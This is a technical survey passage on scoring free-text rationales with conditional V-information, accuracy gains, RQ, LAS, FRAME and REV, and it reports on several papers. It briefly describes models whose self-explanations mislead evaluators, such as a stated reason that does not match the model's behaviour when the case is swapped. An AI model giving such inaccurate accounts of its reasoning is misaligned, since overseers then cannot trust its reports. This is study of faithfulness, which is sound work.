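Overfitting makes the estimate worse as training continues. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. The models' held-out estimates were similar for the first three passes, then diverged and declined. All four were lowest after the tenth pass, although accuracy had barely dropped. Researchers should therefore stop training when the loss stops falling on held-out examples that are not used for the final estimate.

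Too little training data has a similar effect. To check for this, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT on growing fractions of SNLI. On average, 80% of the data gave the same estimate as all of it, which suggests that the training set was large enough. But SNLI is large, and the estimate may not level off in the same way on a set of a few thousand rationales.

The largest negative values can come from a mismatch between the training and test rationales, which the procedure assumes follow the same distribution. Suppose an evaluator for a two-option task was trained on rationales that always support the correct option, and it gives the supported option a probability of 0.95. If a researcher uses it to score rationales that always support the wrong option, the correct label gets a probability of 0.05. With a baseline of 0.50, the gain is −3.32 bits. An evaluator trained on these misleading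 rationales would learn to choose the option they don't support, and the same rationales would score +0.93 bits.

Only the second number estimates the conditional V-information of the misleading rationales. The first is still useful because it measures how misleading rationales affect a reader who expects sound explanations, and it gives bad rationales the low score most people would want. A researcher who reports a mean gain should therefore state which rationales the evaluator trained on.

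Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, avoid the mismatch by training separate evaluators for each population. They measure how much the text of a product listing on Etsy, an online marketplace, reveals about whether an AI agent would select the product. To compare listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT, they train one pair of evaluators for each period and use each pair to score held-out listings from its own period.

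### The error bound

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error. Let N be the number of examples and Î_V the estimate. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4ℜ_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can fit random plus and minus signs on N examples. A family that can fit random signs can also fit chance patterns in the data. ℜ_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples.

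The theorem assumes that every log-probability a member of V can return lies between −B and B. Xu and colleagues state the result for V-information without a baseline, but their proof bounds the error of each entropy separately and adds the two bounds, so the same argument works for conditional V-information.

The guarantee is weak for datasets of ordinary size. Suppose no evaluator in the family gives a label a probability below 1%, so that B is 4.605. With the 7,598 training examples that Chen and colleagues used for ECQA and a confidence level of 95%, the second term is 0.287 nats. This is almost as large as the entire gain in the four-question example, even before the complexity term is added. Lowering the second term to 0.01 nats would take more than six million examples. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that error grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks with the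 amount of data.

There are two further obstacles to applying it. The first is that an ordinary neural network can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite B exists. This also matters in practice, because one label with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the total loss. Researchers can enforce a limit by mixing every prediction with a small share of uniform guessing. With five options and a 1% share, no probability falls below 0.002, and B is 6.2.

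The other obstacle is that the theorem concerns an estimate whose predictors are fitted and evaluated on the same examples. That estimate can never be negative, because it is the exact V-information of the sample. The usual estimate averages losses over held-out examples, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best fit to the sample. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large language model does not guarantee this, and that they assume the trained model is the best one.

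### Choosing the evaluator

A larger family can't raise any of the V-entropies. For V-information without a baseline, Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that a task is at least as easy for the larger family. Their argument requires that both families can match the overall label frequencies, so that the entropy without input is the same for both and only the entropy with input can fall.

This conclusion doesn't carry over to rationales. The baseline evaluator now reads the question, so both entropies can fall, and the change in the gain depends on which one falls further. In this invented example, every question in a five-option dataset gives the same probabilities:

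| Evaluator | Probability without the rationale | Probability with the rationale | Entropy without (bits) | Entropy with (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.74 | 0.26 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Large | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The small evaluator can hardly connect the rationale to the options. The medium one can, and it needs the rationale to answer well. The large one can already answer from the question, so the same rationale adds only 0.03 bits. No rationale could add more than 0.04 bits for this evaluator, because the gain can't exceed the entropy that remains after it sees the question. A low gain from a very strong evaluator is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the rationale. Such an evaluator may be able to answer from the question because it memorised the dataset, if its training data included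 the questions and answers.

Hewitt and colleagues advise choosing the model family for reasons outside the theory. For rationales, the choice between a small and a large evaluator depends on whose understanding the text should improve. If the rationales are meant to help a weak model, a similar model is a sensible evaluator. Scores from different evaluators are not directly comparable, so a comparison of rationales should use the same evaluator.

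### Prompting a model instead of training it

Training two evaluators takes a lot of compute when the model is large, and is impossible when the developer does not provide a way to train it. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two trained models with two prompts for one unchanged model. The first prompt contains a few solved examples, each with its input and answer, followed by the test input. The second contains only the answers. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives the correct label after each prompt. Lu and colleagues number the labels so that the answer is always a single token (the unit of text that a model processes).

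They measured the information in an input, not in a rationale. Scoring rationales this way would require including the questions in both prompts and the rationales in only one.

Lu and colleagues tested eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on seven datasets. When they changed the solved examples, the correlation between the old and new scores had a median of 0.71, but it was below 0.3 in 22.9% of cases. They call the scores stable, partly because the means rarely differed significantly between sets of examples. Similar means are weak evidence of stability, because individual scores can change a lot while the mean stays the same. They recommend the original method for smaller models that are easy to train, and say that the prompted version still needs a theoretical analysis.

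The results for their largest model, a version of GPT-3, show how far prompted scores can be from V-information. On CoLA it was right 72.4% of the time, with a mean score of 1.16 bits when right and −7.68 bits when wrong. These figures imply an overall mean of about −1.3 bits, although V-information by definition can't be negative. The same calculation gives only 0.11 bits for the first 500 test examples of SNLI, while BERT, a much smaller model, reached about 1.2 bits on the full test set after training.

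The prompted baseline was poor as well. When GPT-3 was right on SNLI, its mean score was 2.51 bits. A score can't exceed the label's negative log-probability under the baseline, so the answers-only prompt must have given these labels a geometric mean probability of at most 0.18. A trained baseline would give each of the three labels about 0.33. Confident mistakes make the scores too low, but a baseline as weak as this one makes them too high.

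This is partly because a frozen model generally fails optional ignorance, which requires V to contain a version of the model that receives the rationale but answers as if there were none. If V contains only one model with one fixed prompt, it has no such version unless the rationale never affects the model's output. If V instead contains the model with every possible prompt, some prompt would have to make the model disregard every rationale completely. An instruction to ignore the rationale might come close, but it isn't guaranteed to work exactly. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues on theoretical grounds that the limited information and capacity of prompts create an "expressivity floor", a limit on how well prompting alone can adapt a model to a task.

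Without optional ignorance, V-information can be negative, as with the frozen first layer. Xu and colleagues prove that it can also be positive when the text is independent of the label. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes an extreme case, in which the family is a single predictor that always answers with complete certainty. If that predictor is ever wrong, its loss is infinite and the subtraction may be undefined.

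To restore optional ignorance for the rationale, we can add a second function to the family that always replaces the rationale with r₀. The best predictor is then whichever of the two has the lower average loss, so the conditional V-information is the mean prompted gain or zero, whichever is larger. This follows the definition but hides how much a misleading rationale worsens the model's predictions. For many purposes it is better to report the negative gain and describe it as the effect of the rationale on one model with one prompt.

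Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect accuracy, so *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) averages each model's accuracy gain over 24 prompt templates. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) examines the case where a prompt asks for reasoning but the researcher reads the probabilities of the answer options immediately. The model is about to write an explanation at that point, so these probabilities may not reflect the answer it would eventually give. A prompt for scoring a rationale should therefore end where the next token is the answer.

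*PromptNCE* (2026) prompts language models for probability estimates and uses them to calculate a related quantity, pointwise mutual information, which is the single-example version of Shannon's mutual information. It compares five ways of doing this on three datasets with reference values derived from human data.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) measures how much a chain of reasoning lowers the entropy of the model's own predictions. This method needs no additional model, but it rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct. In the frisbee example, the evaluator's five probabilities from the question alone have an entropy of 2.01 bits. Suppose the rationale for "tree" raises that option to 0.84, lowers "air" to 0.10 and leaves 0.02 for each of the others. The entropy falls to 0.88 bits, so the rationale appears to provide 1.13 bits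 of information, even though its pointwise score for the correct label, "air", is −2 bits.

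## Measuring the gain in accuracy

Before researchers scored rationales by log-probability, they counted how many more labels an evaluator predicted correctly with the rationale than without it. Many still do, because the result is easy to compute and explain.

### From log loss to zero-one loss

V-entropy is based on log loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label. Zero-one loss is cruder. It is 0 if a predictor gives its highest probability to the correct label, and 1 otherwise. Its average is the error rate, so the lowest expected zero-one loss is 1 minus the best accuracy that V allows. Write this loss as L_V, and the best accuracy as Acc:

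L_V(Y|X) = 1 − Acc(Y|X)

L_V(Y|X,R) = 1 − Acc(Y|X,R)

L_V(Y|X) − L_V(Y|X,R) = Acc(Y|X,R) − Acc(Y|X)

The last line is the accuracy gain. Like conditional V-information, it is never negative, because the proof relies on optional ignorance and works for any loss. It also satisfies the chain rule, because the middle terms still cancel.

The accuracy gain is still an analogue of conditional V-information, because Xu and colleagues' definition specifies log loss. With log loss and a family that contains every function, conditional V-information equals Shannon's conditional mutual information, which is zero only when the label doesn't depend on the rationale once the question is known. The accuracy gain can be zero even when the label does depend on the rationale. Suppose the question makes option A 90% likely, and the rationale raises this to 99% in half of cases and lowers it to 81% in the other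 half. The best guess is always A, so the accuracy gain is zero, but the rationale provides 0.08 bits of information about the label.

In practice, researchers train the evaluators on log loss and count correct answers only afterward, rather than searching V for its most accurate member. A tiny change in a network's weights usually leaves all its predicted labels the same, so zero-one loss gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

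Because of this mismatch, the accuracy gain can be negative even when training is perfect. For example, a family might contain only predictors that ignore the rationale and one that reads it. The rationale points to A in 30% of cases and to B in 25%, always correctly. In the other 45% it is vague, and the label is A. The predictor that reads the rationale gives 99% to the option that a clear rationale supports, but only 49% to A when the rationale is vague. Its log loss is 0.47 bits, against 0.81 for the best predictor that ignores the rationale, so training selects it. However, it guesses B whenever the rationale is vague, so its accuracy is only 55%, while always guessing A would be right 75% of the time. The rationale therefore has an entropy gain of 0.34 bits and an accuracy gain of −20 points.

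For the four-question example, suppose that each question has two options, so the evaluator is right whenever the correct label has a probability above 0.5:

| Question | Probability without | Probability with | Correct without | Correct with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
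| Mean | | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The accuracy gain is 25 percentage points, all from question 2. In general, the gain is the share of answers that the rationale corrects minus the share it changes from right to wrong. The standard error is also 25 percentage points, as large as the gain, whereas the standard error of the entropy gain was about half the entropy gain.

### Simulatability

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. The first observers were people in user studies, but because such studies are expensive, a language model now often takes their place. Some studies report only the observer's accuracy with the explanation, while others, including *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, report the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation.

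### RQ and the gold label

Wiegreffe and colleagues compute the same difference for gold labels and call it rationale quality, or RQ:

RQ = accuracy on gold labels given X and R − accuracy on gold labels given X

They trained two separate evaluators, both versions of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They then scored three kinds of rationale. People wrote the first kind. The second came from a pipeline, in which one model writes a rationale from the question alone and another model answers from that rationale. The third came from a joint model that produces an answer and a rationale together. The scores are in percentage points:

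| Dataset | Human | Pipeline | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 7.77 | −1.63 | −0.86 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 21.26 | −12.11 | −6.21 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 19.09 | −12.77 | −6.06 |

On CoS-E 1.0, the evaluator answered 90.42% of questions correctly when given human rationales. This implies an accuracy of 69.16% from the question alone and 57.05% with the pipeline's rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that a model writes better rationales when it also produces the answer. To check the automatic score, one of them rated 60 examples from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with it 82.5% of the time.

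The evaluator had trained on human rationales, so a model's rationale for a wrong answer would push it toward that answer. The negative scores therefore don't show that the texts were useless.

RQ also depends on how often the explained model is right. Suppose that a model's rationales always lead the evaluator to the model's own answer. The evaluator's accuracy with the rationales is then the model's accuracy, so

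RQ = accuracy of the explained model − accuracy of the evaluator from the question alone

Hase and colleagues found that T5-Base answered about 69% of the CoS-E 1.0 questions correctly, whether or not it also learned to write explanations. The evaluator's accuracy without rationales was about the same. Even rationales that perfectly supported the joint model's answers would therefore have had an RQ close to zero, which makes −6.21 look less bad. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may come from wrong answers rather than poor rationales.

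This problem disappears if the label is the model's own answer. The same perfectly consistent rationales would bring the evaluator's accuracy to 100%, and the gain would be the share of the model's answers that the evaluator could not predict from the question alone. However, the gain would not measure whether those answers are correct.

### LAS and its two leakage groups

Hase and colleagues use predicted labels in their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). For human rationales, the label is the answer that the person was explaining. The simulator predicts each label from the input and the rationale together, from the input alone, and from the rationale alone. If it predicts the label correctly from the rationale alone, the rationale counts as leaking the label.

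Let cᵢ(X,R) be 1 if the simulator is right on example i given the input and the rationale, and 0 if it is wrong, and define cᵢ(X) in the same way for the input alone. Then

LAS₀ = mean of cᵢ(X,R) − cᵢ(X) over the non-leaking rationales

LAS₁ = mean of cᵢ(X,R) − cᵢ(X) over the leaking rationales

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The two groups have equal weight whatever their sizes, to keep the larger one from dominating. For example, suppose that eight of ten rationales leak. Four of these correct the simulator's answer and the other four change nothing, so LAS₁ is 0.5. Of the two that do not leak, one spoils a correct answer and the other changes nothing, so LAS₀ is −0.5. LAS is zero, although the ordinary accuracy gain is 0.3. (If all ten leaked, LAS would be undefined.)

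Human rationales leaked about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. Each non-leaking rationale therefore counts almost six times as much as a leaking one on CoS-E and about 32 times as much on e-SNLI, so the score is sensitive to a small number of examples.

Hase and colleagues trained one simulator for all three predictions by randomly hiding the input or the rationale during training. Without this random hiding, the simulator relied too much on the rationale and did worse from the input alone than a model trained for that task. On CoS-E, they chose settings that never hid the input, so the simulator was not trained to predict from the rationale alone, although the leakage test depends on that prediction. They counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities because T5's probabilities were poorly calibrated. When they calibrated the probabilities and sorted the rationales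 into up to 100 leakage groups, LAS typically changed by less than one point.

They scored human rationales and four systems built on T5-Base. The scores are in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Source of the rationale | CoS-E 1.0 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 4.31 ± 1.97 |
| Joint model, rationale from the question only | −7.07 ± 3.59 | −15.83 ± 1.81 |
| Joint model, rationale from the question and its answer | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 4.34 ± 4.12 |
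| Separate writer, rationale from the question only | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 0.55 ± 0.87 |
| Separate writer, one rationale for each option | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 6.74 ± 4.53 |

Systems that wrote a rationale for a known answer did better than those that wrote from the question alone, which agrees with the RQ results. The first joint model scored below zero because its non-leaking rationales tended to mislead the simulator. Scores can therefore be negative even with predicted labels, since a model can write a rationale that points away from its own answer.

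The human score on CoS-E is lower than the RQ of 21.26 for the same dataset mainly because of the leakage groups. The simulator was right 90.11% of the time with human rationales. If its accuracy from the question alone was near the 68.84% of an ordinary T5-Base model, the unadjusted gain was about 21 points. With a leakage rate of 85%, this implies a gain of roughly 24 points for leaking rationales and 5 points for the others.

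The CoS-E result for human rationales held up when Hase and colleagues retrained the models with two other random seeds (15.46 and 16.16). The e-SNLI result is less reliable. It ranged from 1.68 to 5.34 across seeds and was −1.09 ± 2.69 with another simulator, RoBERTa-Large.

### Comparing LAS with human judgments

To find out whether a T5 simulator behaves like a human one, three of the researchers played the simulator themselves on 600 examples. None of them saw the same example in more than one form. Their judgments of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the model's. For the gain on each example, which is −1, 0 or 1, the rank correlation was 0.29:

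| Gain for the T5 simulator | Human −1 | Human 0 | Human 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| 0 | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| 1 | 5 | 104 | 50 |

The T5 and human simulators agree on 351 of 600 examples (58.5%). Always answering 0, meaning that the rationale made no difference, would have agreed with the people on 438 (73%). When a rationale helped T5, it helped the human simulator in only 31% of cases. In most of the others, the person could already predict the answer without the rationale or still could not predict it with the rationale. LAS may be informative as an average over many rationales, but these results are weak support for using it to judge individual ones.

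In a second test, crowdworkers rated explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they supported the chosen answer. The ratings had little relation to the gain. Among leaking CoS-E rationales, the average rating was 2.39 when the gain was −1, 2.65 when it was 0 and 2.58 when it was 1. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the rationale alone, so the workers seem to have preferred explanations that revealed the answer.

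Later papers describe these results too favourably. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite them as showing moderate to high correlation with both experts and crowdworkers. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) justify using LAS on the grounds that it "highly correlates with human judgment".

### FRAME's three axioms

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested the scores without human judges. They used the model's predicted label itself as a reference rationale, because no text could be more consistent with the label. From this they derived three axioms for a good score:

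1. The reference rationale should score higher than any other.
2. Rewording the reference should barely change the score, while changing its meaning should change it a lot.
3. The score of the reference should not depend on how well the explained model does its task.

They compared RQ, a predicted-label score similar to that of Hase and colleagues but without leakage groups, and a new version of the predicted-label score whose evaluators had no pretraining. Each cell gives the result in percentage points for e-SNLI and then for CoS-E 1.0:

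| Test | RQ | Predicted label | Predicted label, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the reference (higher is better) | −1.70 / 17.93 | 9.10 / 18.60 | 54.77 / 23.83 |
| Change when the meaning changes (higher is better) | 40.53 / 83.09 | 5.23 / 15.09 | 40.83 / 26.21 |
| Gap between the model's right and wrong answers (lower is better) | 20.18 / 27.56 | 32.97 / 23.20 | 1.85 / 5.37 |

Neither existing score satisfied all three axioms. Both did badly on the first axiom for e-SNLI, where evaluators were on average only about 1% more accurate with the reference rationale than with other rationales. RQ did well on the second, but the predicted-label score changed little when the rationale's meaning changed. Both failed the third because the same kind of rationale scored very differently depending on whether the model had answered correctly.

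Chan and colleagues argue that pretraining hides the contribution of the rationale because it lets the evaluator answer from its own knowledge. They tried a similar comparison with five people and 50 CoS-E questions. To keep the people from using their knowledge of English, they replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The reference scored 71.6 points with the altered text and 51.6 with ordinary text.

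Part of the advantage on the first axiom is automatic, because a gain can't exceed 100 points minus the accuracy without the rationale, and an evaluator that knows less therefore has more room to improve. The axiom is also a questionable standard for explanations, since a text that only repeats the answer gets the top score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such a text provides very little information about anyone's reasoning, and recommend looking beyond this type of score.

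### Results for recent models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) avoids the problem of repeated answers by asking the evaluator about a different question. In one example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The evaluator then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two features. Because the evaluator already knows the first answer, an explanation that only restates it provides no new information.

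If X′ is the new question and Y′ the model's answer to it, the gain is

Acc(Y′|X,Y,X′,R) − Acc(Y′|X,Y,X′)

They measured this for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as evaluators, without extra training. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 3.78 to 10.82 points. Some of the results, in percent and percentage points:

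| Explained model | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73 | 69.51 | 3.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37 | 81.19 | 10.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50 | 82.05 | 9.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00 | 81.38 | 7.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62 | 79.68 | 8.06 |

For GPT-5.2, the explanations removed about a third of the evaluators' errors. But the gain in accuracy depends heavily on the evaluator. Averaged over the explained models, the gain was 11.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, which was right 65.0% of the time without explanations, and 4.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which was right 79.4% of the time without them.

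Some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the evaluators. Without explanations, they too often predicted that the model would change its answer. The evaluator gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where there was none, and explanations lowered this to 18.2%.

The explanations also contained little that another model could not have written. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The share of errors removed fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, but the substitutes retained 88% to 95% of the gain, so any such knowledge accounts for only a small part of it.

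An average gain can hide explanations that mislead. Across ten models, the share of explanations that led all five evaluators to the wrong answer ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that self-explanations improved accuracy for both people and language models on StrategyQA, though the models being explained were older ones such as GPT-4. Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by an average of 31.5 points for a weaker evaluator and 15.6 points for a stronger one. Step-by-step reasoning raised it by about as much, 30.2 and 14.9 points.

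Explanations seem to help less outside such structured tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to open-ended prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function because its parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them nearly eliminated the error. Evaluators had to predict whether such an edit would change a model's behaviour. All five evaluators, including the strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted no better with explanations from two Qwen models than with the original conversation alone. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weak evaluators but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

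A small gain can also mean that the evaluator barely uses the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave evaluators examples of a classifier's decisions with explanations, then asked them to predict its decisions on new texts. They chose new texts of which the classifier got half wrong, so an evaluator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, evaluators scored above 70% on several datasets, so they also reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

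Explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four evaluators, and telling the evaluator to imitate the classifier generally lowered them. The gains were clearest on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the label was harder to guess. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the explained model is wrong, because an evaluator can't predict the model's answer in those cases just by solving the task.

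## Measuring the gain in log-probability

Scores based on log-probability apply the definition of conditional V-information directly. The simplest one uses the question X as the baseline and estimates I_V(R→Y|X).

### The question as the baseline

*Chart-RVR* (2025) uses this score for models that answer questions about charts, with Qwen2.5VL-72B as the evaluator. Rationales from ordinary step-by-step prompting lowered the probability that the evaluator assigned to the correct answer. Rationales from models trained to explain their answers generally raised it, but they lowered it on ChartQA, one of the test sets. The paper attributes the ChartQA result to memorisation.

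Goel, Daheim and Gurevych (2024) use the same kind of baseline in *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting*. Their task is to rewrite negative thoughts as more positive ones, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. The label is the whole rewritten thought, and the rationale is a series of probing questions with answers. The average gain was positive on all three datasets, and they conclude that the rationales provide new information.

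However, GPT-4 wrote these rationales with the rewritten thought in its prompt, so part of the gain may come from the rationales repeating the label. In one example, the rewritten thought begins "I am not a failure", and the rationale ends with "I'm not a complete failure".

The main objection to using the question as the baseline is that a rationale that only restates the answer gets a high score, as in the frisbee example. *RORA* measured this effect on StrategyQA. The relevant facts people had collected for each question gave a gain of 0.121 nats, while a sentence that only stated the answer, such as "The answer is True", gave 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two equally likely options.

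### REV and the vacuous rationale

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) had already distinguished an explanation's validity from its usefulness. Restating the question with the answer filled in can be valid, but it doesn't give anyone the information they need. Human raters in the study therefore checked whether each explanation contained anything that the question and answer did not.

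Chen and colleagues build this check into the baseline. Their score, REV (Rationale Evaluation with conditional V-information), replaces the question X with a restatement of this kind, the vacuous rationale B:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

For a single example, with g as the baseline evaluator and g′ as the one that also reads the rationale,

REV(x,y,r) = log g′[b,r](y) − log g[b](y)

The question enters the formula only through b, and neither evaluator takes the question itself or the list of options as input. Goel and colleagues also call their score REV, but they condition on the input, so scores published under this name can have different baselines.

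For commonsense questions, a T5 model trained to combine a question and its answer into a statement writes b. For example, it turns "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" into "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For e-SNLI, a template joins the two sentences with "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to", depending on the label. Another model then paraphrases the result so that the evaluators can't just learn the template, producing sentences such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach."

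Both evaluators start from T5 Large and train on gold labels. The baseline evaluator learns to predict the label from b alone, and the other learns to predict it from b and a human rationale. They can then score any rationale for any label, including a model's wrong answer, with b rebuilt from the label the rationale supports.

An evaluator that sees a sentence containing the label, but hasn't seen the question, can't be sure which words are the label. The sentence about mushrooms could also answer the question of what people can keep fresh in the refrigerator, and then the label would be "personal mushrooms". Because of this uncertainty, a rationale can score above zero.

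A positive score means the rationale adds information in favour of the label beyond what b provides, and zero means it adds none. Chen and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the rationale doesn't support the label. Asked what enables most people to transport themselves, a model answered "own cars" but wrote a rationale about helicopters, and the rationale scored −0.19.

Negative scores can have other causes. For a question about where to find popcorn in a public place, the label was "movie theater." The rationale "Popcorn can be found in a public place" scored −1.27, although it doesn't support any other option. The evaluator was trained on human rationales, which in ECQA typically include the answer, so omitting the answer may have been enough to lower the score.

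### Scores on four datasets

Chen and colleagues scored human rationales and three kinds of rationale from T5 Large. The model wrote one kind for the gold label, one after giving its own answer, and one before giving its own answer. These are the average scores:

| Dataset | Human | Model, for the gold label | Model, after its answer | Model, before its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
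| CoS-E 1.11 | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Each dataset has its own evaluators and vacuous rationales, so scores are safer to compare along a row than down a column. In every row, the rationales written before the answer score lowest. In that setting, Chen and colleagues made the model choose the most probable option after writing its rationale, so the rationale and the answer were often less closely related.

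ECQA's human rationales score much higher than CoS-E's, which agrees with the earlier finding that judges overwhelmingly preferred ECQA. On CoS-E, the model's rationales score higher than the human ones it was trained on. For example, one question asks where experimenters with combustible mixtures kept a fire extinguisher, and the answer is "chemistry lab". The human rationale, "mixtures mixing fruitsa", scored −0.17. The model's rationale, that chemistry labs deal with combustible mixtures in their experiments, scored 0.74 even though it adds little to the question.

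### How REV compares with RQ and LAS

When Chen and colleagues scored the vacuous rationales themselves on ECQA, REV was low, while RQ and LAS were high. *RORA* includes a similar comparison on ECQA with the smaller T5-Base as the evaluator. RQ and LAS are accuracy gains, here written as fractions:

| Rationale | REV | RQ | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.284 | 0.425 | 0.365 |
| Vacuous | 0.013 | 0.402 | 0.425 |
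| "The answer is ..." | −0.010 | 0.432 | 0.506 |

RQ gives nearly the same score to a human explanation and a vacuous one, and LAS scores the vacuous one higher. REV scores the human explanation clearly higher. But REV's low score for vacuous rationales follows almost directly from its definition, because the vacuous rationale is a copy of the baseline. The test doesn't show that REV would also give a low score to a restatement in different words.

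Some of Chen and colleagues' own examples suggest that a rationale can often score highly without explaining much. One question asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and the label is "get tired". A model's rationale said little more than that this is likely "if you are getting tired", and it scored 1.36. Another question asks what you might do plenty of when you get together with friends to watch a film. The rationale repeated the question almost word for word, ending with "you might do plenty of fun", and scored 1.47. Human rationales on the same dataset average 0.242.

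### Human judges and irrelevant sentences

To compare REV with human judgment, Chen and colleagues took 230 ECQA questions and one rationale of each kind for every question. Three crowdworkers decided whether each rationale justified the given answer and, if so, rated from 0 to 3 how much it added beyond the question and answer. A rationale got −1 if most of them said it did not justify the answer.

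The workers ranked human rationales first, then the model's rationales for the gold label, then those it wrote after giving its own answer, and finally those it wrote before answering. REV gave the same ranking, while RQ and LAS reversed the last two. This supports REV, but the ranking covers only four averages, and REV separates the last two by only 0.024 on the full test set. The workers' instructions defined additional information much as REV does, so their ratings are a fair test of whether REV measures additional information, but not of whether additional information is what makes an explanation good.

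The four kinds of rationale ranked in the same order on ECQA whether the evaluator was T5 Large, T5 Base, BART Large or GPT-2 Large. The scores differed, with T5 Large giving the highest. Chen and colleagues tried only one way of constructing b and left the effect of other constructions to future work.

They also tested whether a rationale can score well just by containing the label. For 250 ECQA questions, they took a sentence containing the correct answer from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements, and scored it as if it were a rationale. These sentences averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for the human rationales for the same questions. (The human average is well above the 0.794 for the whole test set, so the sample may not be typical.)

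For a question about how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, the human rationale defined a bark as the sharp cry of a dog, fox or seal, and scored 2.11. The rationale "Bark is covering" scored −4.37. For a question about where to put a car near your house, however, the nonsensical rationale "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as much as the human rationale's 0.48.

The test shows that naming the label is not enough for a high score. It is less clear that REV detects relevance itself. Hewitt and colleagues prove that a text independent of both the label and the baseline has a conditional V-information of exactly zero, so the large negative scores probably come from the mismatch with the human rationales that the evaluator trained on.

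REV also gives each rationale a graded score, whereas the accuracy gain on a single example can only be −1, 0 or 1.

### Rationales for wrong answers

REV can be high even when the answer is wrong, because both b and y in the formula come from the label that the rationale supports. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to a model's input. Without noise, the model answered the housework question correctly. With heavy noise, it answered "backache" and explained that backache means being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. That rationale scored 1.33, close to the 1.36 for the one it gave without noise. The score reached zero only when the noise made the output incoherent.

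In this example, the answer is wrong and the definition of backache is false. REV has no term for either error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They say that REV does not replace accuracy and that researchers should report both, using accuracy to measure whether the answers are correct and REV to measure how much the rationales add in support of them. They suggest that future work could combine the two in one score.

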